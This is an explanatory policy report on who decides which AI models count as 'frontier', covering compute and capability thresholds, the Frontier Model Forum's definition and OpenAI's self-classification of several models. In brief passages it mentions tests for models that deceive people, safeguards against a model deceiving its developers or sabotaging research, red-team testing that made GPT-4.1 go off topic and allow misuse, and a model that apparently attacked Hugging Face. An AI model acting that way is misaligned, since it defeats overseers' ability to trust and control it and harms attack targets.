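# Whether AI companies can be trusted to say which of their models are frontier models, and how governments could check

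## What it means to call a model "frontier", and who decides

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions and reason through problems in many fields, whereas most older AI systems did a single job. The set of frontier models changes quickly because developers keep releasing stronger ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed eight examples as of March 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Fourteen months later, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven, none of which were among the earlier eight.

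People also disagree about what "frontier" should mean. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several usages: some writers compare a model with the best of its day, some add that it must be capable of severe harm to public safety, governments mostly go by the amount of computation used in training, and a few critics call the term hype. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar twelve-month test.

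The disagreement matters because legal duties now depend on the label. In California, every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and the largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Governments also tend to focus their testing on models with the label. In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models, and Sexton notes that some developers voluntarily work with it on deeper checks.

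### Setting the criterion, applying it, checking the result

To classify a model as "frontier" or not, someone has to set a criterion and someone has to apply it to the model. Someone may also check that it was applied correctly. Public debate often fails to separate these steps. Suppose a state law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The legislature set that criterion. A developer applies it by adding up the operations in a training run, getting 8 × 10^25, and concluding that the law does not cover the model. An inspector could check this by asking for the logs and repeating the sum.

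In self-designation, a developer or a body run by developers decides whether a model meets a definition. This is mainly about applying the criterion, so a precise number in a statute does not remove it, because someone still has to calculate whether a model exceeds that number. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, explicitly included self-designation by covering models above a certain training cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

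Different parties can make the three decisions. Under the state laws now in force or about to take effect, legislators set the criterion and developers apply it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that under the US executive order of 2026, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count. Under companies' internal safety policies, the company both sets the criterion and applies it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define their own capability thresholds for stronger safeguards.

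A developer can misapply a criterion without meaning to evade it. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how people who share models on the website Hugging Face refer to the EU's AI Act. One model owner took an indicative compute figure from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, treated it as a threshold in the Act, and concluded that the model was not a general-purpose model.

### Three kinds of criterion

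Lawmakers have used three kinds of criteria: training compute, measured capability, and the size or revenue of the company. These differ in when anyone can know whether they are met and in what an outsider would need to confirm it.

| Criterion | When the answer is first known | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | As an estimate, before training starts | Training logs, or records from the data centres |
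| Measured capability | After training | Access to the model and an agreed test |
| Company size or revenue | At the end of the financial year | The company's accounts, including its affiliates' |

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Sexton compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. It measures the amount of work done, not the speed. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach the higher figure.

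Compute appeals to lawmakers because it is a single number that a developer can predict. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies a weakness in using compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Both relationships can weaken. Developers learn to get more capability out of each operation, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, can produce highly capable models at a fraction of the cost. A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. When the Biden administration first used 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had crossed that threshold. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and the research organisation Epoch AI projects roughly 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition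 Should Too* (2026) cites these figures as evidence that a rule meant for a handful of systems is drifting from its purpose. The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when its export controls defined "supercomputer" by operations per second. It had to raise the number repeatedly as ordinary computers improved, and the measure eventually stopped working.

A capability threshold more directly addresses what lawmakers worry about. It might cover any model that scores above a given level at finding software flaws, however the developer trained it. But general ability is hard to measure. Developers and researchers rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks or questions, and experts disagree over which ones are meaningful. Developers also can't run these tests until the model exists.

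Compute and capability are hard to verify for different reasons. A developer can state its compute quite exactly, but outsiders can see almost none of it. Capability is difficult for everyone to measure, though Bommasani and colleagues point out that an outsider with access can rerun the developer's test. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes compute as easy to monitor and verify, whereas *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it reviewed all rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of confirming them. These claims are compatible, because the operator of a data centre could confirm a figure, but those governments had not set up any system for asking.

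Revenue is the easiest of the three to confirm but the least informative about a model. Bommasani and colleagues warn against relying on generic company-level tests, since a small firm can build a powerful model (they cite China's DeepSeek), while a test of size alone would catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The three state laws therefore use revenue in addition to compute. A developer above the compute line with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. The purpose, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), is to spare smaller companies and less capable systems.

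### Why the developer knows first

The developer is the first to know how much computing power a model used and what it can do. It plans the computing power before a training run, its machines record the run, and until release no outsider can test the model without the company's permission.

This head start matters because some duties begin early. California treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started to train a frontier model, when outsiders may not yet know about the training run. Brundage and colleagues add that a model can cause harm even if its developer only uses it internally. A regulator that classified models only at public launch would miss the training and internal use that came before.

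### The case for self-designation

The simplest argument for letting companies designate their own frontier models is that they have the relevant facts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as entrusting frontier companies with designing their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise. Regulators in many other fields also leave companies to work out whether a rule applies to them.

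Letting developers declare which of their models are frontier models is also faster and cheaper than relying on a government definition. A US agency usually needs between several months and several years to change a regulatory definition, and the whole list of frontier models can change in that time. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts also no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous term, so a company has a better chance of defeating a government definition that Congress did not clearly authorise. A developer's own declaration avoids most of this delay and legal risk, and it costs little because the company already keeps the figures for internal use.

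Companies also keep details of how they train models secret, because the details are valuable to rivals and some would help attackers. Governments have few people who can interpret them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people, across non-profits and government institutes, work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, and CAISI has substantially fewer resources.

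These are good reasons to let the developer classify its models first, but weaker reasons to let it alone decide. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company can share sensitive commercial information with a government at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. A shortage of government experts is as much a reason to hire some, or to bring in outside auditors, as it is to go without checks. *Trust but Verify* itself combines reliance on companies with public bodies that have the power to test companies' claims.

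### The case against it

The objection to letting companies decide which of their models count as frontier models starts with their incentive to avoid the label, which brings paperwork, scrutiny and possible fines.

New York City's rule on hiring software also relies on companies to decide whether they are covered. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to commission a yearly bias audit and post it online. The duty applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and two firms using the same product can reach different conclusions about whether it does. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an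 employer without a posted audit might have no such software, might have judged its software out of scope, or might be ignoring the rule.

The comparison is limited because frontier laws cover only a few developers and most set a numerical threshold, so an official could ask each developer whether its models meet it. New York's rule covers a very large number of employers, and whether it applies depends on how each one weighs a score in its decisions. But if nobody asks, a developer's silence about a model is no easier to interpret than an employer's missing audit.

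Wright and colleagues also describe deliberate ignorance, the habit of not finding out things that would create a legal risk. This is easier under a capability threshold than under a compute threshold. A developer can hardly avoid knowing roughly how much computing power it bought, but it can avoid learning that its model has passed a capability threshold by not running the relevant test.

A company can also try to shape the criterion itself so that its own models fall outside it. California's SB 1047 shows how much a small change to the criterion can matter. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model of that size from 2024. After protests that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and added a cost floor, so the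 final text covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The change had no immediate effect, since any training run that large already cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, however, the final version would have left out efficient later models that the first would have covered. Legislators made this change in an open process, and a cost floor has the respectable purpose of exempting small developers. When an industry body writes the definition, companies can shape it without going through a legislature.

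Companies also have reasons to claim the label, because it helps them attract customers, investors and recruits by marking them as leading developers. Some companies openly accept the legal duties too. OpenAI, for example, endorsed the Illinois law and published a governance framework designed to fit the three states' requirements. This gives some protection against a leading company denying that an obviously frontier model is one. It gives less protection when a model is close to the legal threshold, because using the word in an advertisement doesn't commit a company to anything. A developer can call a model frontier in its marketing and still hold that the model falls below the legal threshold, and both statements may be true.

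### Two errors, and who pays for them

Any way of deciding which models are frontier models will miss some that belong in the class and impose duties on others that don't pose the risks that justify those duties.

When a frontier model is missed, the harm falls mostly on people outside the company: users, anyone hurt by an accident or an attack, and officials who lack the reports they would need to respond. Competitors that comply are also put at a disadvantage. When a model is wrongly included, the burden falls first on the developer, who faces audits, paperwork and delay. Its customers may lose out too, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a small start-up might give up on a product rather than face an audit it cannot afford. Regulators also have to spread a small staff over models that do not need attention.

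A developer that is honestly unsure whether its model counts as frontier has a reason to decide that it doesn't, because the developer would pay for compliance but suffer only part of any harm that resulted from wrongly leaving the model out. Officials are likely to lean the other way, because they don't pay for compliance and would take the blame if a model they had passed over did serious harm.

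However, a dangerous model can escape the frontier label even when its developer reports truthfully. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a developer correctly reports 9 × 10^25 for a model with dangerous abilities, the fault lies in the threshold, and better checking would not catch the model. Changing the criterion might catch it, while also including more harmless models. One way to reduce that problem, which Brundage and colleagues discuss in connection with audits, is to define the category broadly and let regulators grant quick exemptions. This depends on regulators knowing enough to tell which models to exempt.

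## The Frontier Model Forum's definition and how it would work as a test

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which competing AI developers work together on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Its definition of a frontier model comes from developers rather than a legislature, and depends on what a model can do, not on how much computing power went into it. A government that wanted to leave classification to the industry could adopt this definition, but that would work only if two people who applied it to the same model usually got the same answer.

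### Members, money and rules of entry

Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024. The Forum still had six members in June 2026, according to its executive director's testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). The members do not include xAI, which makes Grok, or any Chinese developer.

Under US tax law the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for trade associations and other business groups. It has a policy against lobbying, and its members' fees pay for its work. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

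Each of the six companies has one employee on the board. Most of these employees work on policy, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The founders planned an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds when they launched the Forum. In 2024 the Forum still expected academics and civil society leaders to serve on an advisory board, but its current description of its governance doesn't mention one.

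To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for handling those risks, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. Finally, it must support outside research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. All of these conditions apply to companies, so the Forum can admit a member without deciding whether any particular model is a frontier model.

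### What the definition covers

The founders' first definition was narrower than the present one. Their launch announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, described frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models" and can do a wide variety of tasks. Read literally, that covers only models more capable than any that already exist.

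By 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had adopted the definition it uses now. To count as frontier, a model must be general-purpose and must outperform "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The Forum says it uses this definition for membership purposes. It made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

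The Frontier Model Forum does not publish a register of frontier models. Its *Publications* page lists issue briefs, technical reports, comments to government agencies and testimony up to July 2026, but nothing that sorts models into frontier and non-frontier. Designating models is not one of the Forum's three mandates, which are to identify best practices, advance the science of AI safety and help organisations share information.

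### Applying the definition to a model

The definition is simple to apply with a single benchmark. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if it outscores every model that has been widely deployed for a year or more. According to Meserole's testimony, top scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, were roughly 60% at the start of 2025 and about 80% a year later. A general-purpose model scoring 65% at the start of 2026 would therefore have been well behind the leaders but still a frontier model by this measure. The definition covers more models when progress is fast than when it is slow.

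A model that breaks the record when it comes out also loses the frontier label 12 months after an equal or better model goes on wide release. A legal duty tied to the definition would end then too, even if millions of people were still using the model. By contrast, the computing power used to train a model doesn't change when a competitor releases something better.

When developers use more than one benchmark, whether a model counts as frontier depends on how the scores are combined, and the Forum gives no rule for combining them. Suppose two older models, X and Y, have been widely deployed for more than a year, and a developer wants to know whether its new model, Z, counts. The scores in this example are invented.

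| Model | Software test | Biology test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (older) | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Y (older) | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Z (new) | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Z has a higher average than either older model, so a developer that goes by averages would call it a frontier model. But X beats it on software and Y beats it on biology, so a developer that requires a lead on every test would not. Both readings of the definition are reasonable. A developer has just as much leeway in choosing benchmarks, since it can leave out the tests on which its model does best.

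The definition also allows a model with ordinary scores elsewhere to qualify by doing unusually well on "high-risk capability assessments". These measure abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research and was developed with money from a research fund that the Forum supports. Counting such models as frontier models makes sense for safety, but outsiders may find it hard to check whether a model qualifies this way. In a March 2025 brief, the Forum set out three tiers for biological safety results: some for the public, some for trusted experts only, and some that companies should keep private.

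Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and Meserole warned that models are close to doing the same on many public cyber benchmarks. Once a model with full marks has been widely deployed for a year, no later model can outperform it on that benchmark, however dangerous it is. Somebody would have to keep replacing the benchmarks, and each replacement could change which models count as frontier models.

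The Forum does not define "widely deployed". A chatbot open to everyone qualifies, but it is less clear whether a model offered only to selected users does. Companies have begun to restrict access to some of their most advanced cyber capabilities in this way. If a powerful restricted model stays out of the comparison group, the score to beat stays lower and more models from other companies count as frontier.

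Only the models in the comparison group have to be widely deployed, so an unreleased model can meet the definition. Outsiders would need the developer's permission to test such a model.

The Forum also doesn't say who would settle these questions for a particular model. *Membership* gives an email address for companies that want to join but no procedure for appeals. In practice each developer would judge its own models, as OpenAI did in 2025 with GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. This matters little for a membership rule, because the worst outcome is that a company stays out of the Forum. Before attaching legal duties to the definition, a legislature would have to specify which benchmarks to use and how to combine them, name someone to decide, and let developers appeal.

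### A similar definition, written for audits

Brundage and colleagues use a very similar definition in their proposal for independent audits of AI companies. Their definition covers any general-purpose AI that trails the leaders by a year or less, judged by its results across many general benchmarks. Like the Forum, they base the definition on capability rather than computing power or money spent.

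Their definition covers systems as well as models. A system is a model together with the software around it, such as tools that let it search the web or run code. A company can therefore count as a frontier developer if it significantly extends what an existing model can do, by training it further or adding tools. The Forum's definition mentions only models, so a developer could test a model without tools, find that it doesn't meet the definition, and then sell it inside a product that performs much better.

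The two definitions also differ on a model that is dangerous in one field and mediocre in the rest. The Forum's definition covers such a model if it outperforms older models on high-risk assessments. Brundage and colleagues use general benchmarks, where the same model might be more than a year behind. The Forum's wording is better on this point for a law concerned with severe harm.

Both definitions use a gap of one year, but the Forum starts counting when a model is widely released. Brundage and colleagues measure from the state of the art and do not require wide release. If a company keeps its best model private for six months, older models could stop counting as frontier models six months sooner or later, depending on whether the private model counts as the state of the art. An outsider might not know that the private model existed.

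### An open-weight model from outside the Forum

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

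A model that matches the leader four months later can still count as a frontier model, because the Forum's definition compares it only with models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Suppose an American company puts a record-breaking closed model on wide release in January 2027, and a company outside the Forum publishes an equally capable open-weight model in May. The open-weight model is a frontier model because it outperforms every model that was widely deployed by May 2026. It keeps that status for eight months, until January 2028, when the American model has been on wide release for a year and joins the comparison group.

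During those eight months, nobody in the Forum has a duty to say so. The developer isn't a member. Members might well test the model, since anyone can download it, but no Forum rule requires them to report the result. A government that relied on the Forum for a list wouldn't learn about this model and would have to test it itself, as the United States has done with some Chinese models.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is one such company. It is not a member of the Forum, and Kahn wrote in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that its Kimi K3 model had shocked the world.

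### The Forum as a judge of which models count

The Forum's main advantage is expertise, since its members build many of the strongest models and know how to test them. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum may therefore learn that a model can do something dangerous before any regulator does. Its definition also keeps up with the field without being revised, unlike a fixed compute threshold.

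However, the Forum's member companies are the source of both its expertise and its conflict of interest. If the Forum classified its members' models, a board of company employees would decide which of their own employers' products were subject to legal duties. If it classified other companies' models, the same people would be imposing costs on competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the industry's safety concerns are sincere, but that the leading companies are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Even if the Forum classified every model correctly, a company might not trust a classification made by its competitors.

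Competition law is another practical difficulty, because classifying unreleased models would require members to tell the Forum how capable those models were and perhaps when they would come out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that US guidance from 2014 gives companies some reassurance about sharing technical information on cyber threats, but doesn't necessarily protect coordination over capabilities or release dates. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning building barriers against new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety. The Forum could reduce the problem by having its own staff or an outside laboratory handle the information,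 so that companies never saw each other's.

The Forum also has no legal power to make companies take part or to demand test results, even from its members. A private body can partly overcome this by offering developers something they want. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that those developers gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. But only a government can grant that protection, and in Ball's plan the government also authorises and oversees the private bodies.

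The Forum has not asked for this role. In the June 2026 testimony, Meserole declined to advocate any policy but urged Congress to build on existing information-sharing channels before creating new institutions.

### Whether any government has proposed relying on the industry

No government appears to have proposed using the Forum's definition or its membership to decide which models a law covers. The United States came closest to relying on an industry body in the summer of 2026, but that was a new body rather than the Forum.

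In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis wanted the body to cover foreign and American models, both open and closed, which would have given it a much wider reach than the Forum. Unlike the Forum, FINRA has a federal supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most brokers must join it by law.

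The Trump administration then drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that produce state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated the draft internally. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration.

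Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all founders of the Forum, plan to set up their own body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027. Unlike the Forum, it would act as a designator. It would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, but the standards could cover them later if their models reach the threshold. Some people in the industry fear that the new body will make it harder for competitors, especially developers of open models, to influence the standards.

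One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such organisations solve the underlying problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow private bodies to check AI companies, but only if the government approves them and keeps the power to act when they fail. The three companies have not yet said what enforcement powers their new authority would have.

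## How OpenAI classed its own models, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, but twice in 2025 it said that a new model was not a frontier model, for reasons that do not match the Forum's definition. One of those models was the largest language model it had built. In 2026, by contrast, it gave two models higher cybersecurity ratings than it had given any earlier model. It made those ratings under a safety policy that it writes, applies and interprets itself. By then California law required OpenAI to follow that policy, so a dispute over the policy's wording became a question of whether the company had broken the law.

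### GPT-4.5, February 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 with a system card, a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. In the first version of the card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and, in the same sentence, that it was the company's largest.

OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.5 added no new frontier capabilities to those of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. GPT-4.5 scored below the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of OpenAI's tests for severe risks. Two outside groups found something similar. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days and placed it between o1 and GPT-4o, the older non-reasoning model that GPT-4.5 built on. Apollo Research, which tests whether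 models deceive people in pursuit of a goal, also placed GPT-4.5 between those two.

The tests therefore supported OpenAI's statement that it already had more capable models in the fields that worry safety researchers. They don't settle whether GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, because that depends on whether a frontier model must be the most capable or only close to it.

Kahn reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI deleted the line within hours, for unclear reasons. Neither the line nor its deletion had much practical effect. OpenAI had already tested the model for severe risks and published the results, and its internal Safety Advisory Group had rated it medium risk. The EU's duties for the most capable models did not begin until that August, and California's began the following January.

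### GPT-4.1, April 2025

Six weeks later, on 14 April, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, and a spokesperson said it would not get one because it was not a frontier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, took a financial-adviser chatbot it had set up for GPT-4o, with 11 written security rules, and replaced the model with GPT-4.1. Over more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The instructions caused part of the gap, since SplxAI got better results after spending four to five hours writing new ones on OpenAI's advice. The tests are weak evidence about severe harm, the main concern of frontier rules. They better support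 a complaint by one of the researchers, Dominik Jurinčić, who expected many businesses to switch because OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models, which are existing models that a developer has trained further. Adler accepted that people can disagree about whether companies need to do this testing.

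When CyberScoop asked about the policy, OpenAI pointed to two of its own documents. Its newly revised safety policy focuses on releases that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not already address. In a 2023 post, OpenAI promised to prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which resembles the Forum's original definition from the same year. GPT-4.1 probably fell outside the 2023 wording. It scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering test, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1 model family*, but the best models had reached roughly 60% by the start of the year.

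A month after the launch, OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) lists scores for factual accuracy, refusals of harmful requests and resistance to attempts to bypass the safety rules. None measures whether the model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

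### The same two models under other criteria

The Forum's current definition compares a new model only with models that have been widely available for at least 12 months. For GPT-4.5, that means models released by the end of February 2024. These include GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, but not GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*. OpenAI's reasoning models came out even later, so every model that OpenAI named as better than GPT-4.5 was too recent to count.

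GPT-4o is a useful stand-in for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, because it replaced GPT-4 Turbo and is a stricter comparison than the definition requires. On PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people, GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly, against 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1. Kahn reported that GPT-4.5 also beat GPT-4o by a significant margin on several other benchmarks, though only slightly on some. GPT-4.5 therefore very probably does better than GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo too.

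GPT-4o came out 11 months before GPT-4.1, so it again narrowly misses the comparison group. GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, which implies a score of about 33% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's in 80% of direct comparisons. GPT-4.1 very probably met the Forum's definition too, although a full check of either model would have to include older models from other companies.

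Checking GPT-4.5 against a compute threshold requires knowing its training compute, which OpenAI has not published. In the model's card, OpenAI reports that computational efficiency improved more than tenfold over GPT-4, but this figure does not measure total compute. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimated that GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. It assumed five times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and twice as much training data, and it warned that its size estimates had wide error bars.

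If that estimate is right, GPT-4.5 passed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP as long as GPT-4 used more than 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25, which would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26. If the multiple was five instead of ten, GPT-4.5 would be at about the American threshold. Either way, it would be far above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

| Criterion | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
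|---|---|---|
| More powerful overall than the industry frontier (OpenAI, 2023) | No | Probably not |
| Better than all models widely deployed for 12 months (the Forum) | Very probably | Very probably |
| More than 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Almost certainly, on outside estimates | Not known |
| More than 10^26 FLOP (California, New York, Illinois) | Probably, on outside estimates | Not known |

A model trained with less compute can outperform one trained with more. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same week as GPT-4.5 and told Interconnects that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared to be ahead of GPT-4.5 on the benchmark scores that early users posted. A law based only on the 10^26 FLOP threshold would probably have covered GPT-4.5 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

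OpenAI could therefore have defended either answer for GPT-4.5 without misstating any facts. Anyone checking the company's statement would have needed to know which definition it used, and OpenAI did not cite one in the card.

### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that it first published in December 2023. The policy originally barred OpenAI from releasing any model it rated above medium risk. OpenAI rewrote the policy on 15 April 2025, the day after GPT-4.1's launch. Under the new version, it could release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported.

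The revised framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI applies them in three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews the test results and decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck that stops attackers from working on a large scale, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI pledged to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

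### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed sentence

By late 2025 OpenAI expected its models to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity soon, and it was planning as though each new model could do so. Its models' scores on one type of hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

OpenAI first applied its High rating on 5 February 2026, to a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. It had set a warning level on each of three cyber tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. In a simulated computer network, for instance, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considers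 passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. However, Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that the model solved none of the problems in its test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI chose the higher rating anyway and turned on the safeguards that go with it. It monitored conversations for signs of attacks and required people who often used the riskier functions to verify their identity. OpenAI could have waited for firmer proof if it had only wanted to avoid restrictions.

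The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out another set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging research while the company used it internally. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that leaving them out broke SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

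OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, it had called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them.

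OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that is good at hacking but cannot work alone for long is less able to sabotage anything. The company also published its interpretation in the model's card, before the public accusation. But it did so only when it released the first model to which the rule might apply, and the interpretation removed a duty that OpenAI would have struggled to meet, since it acknowledged in the same card that its monitoring of internal use was not yet an adequate safeguard against these risks.

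OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also limited. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy and no threshold for it, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. According to the card, CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

OpenAI handled uncertainty differently in the two decisions. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it assumed that the model had it. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to assume that the model did not have it. Either approach can be reasonable on its own, but using both for the same model let OpenAI apply only the safeguards it already had ready.

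### Whether the model that attacked Hugging Face was Critical

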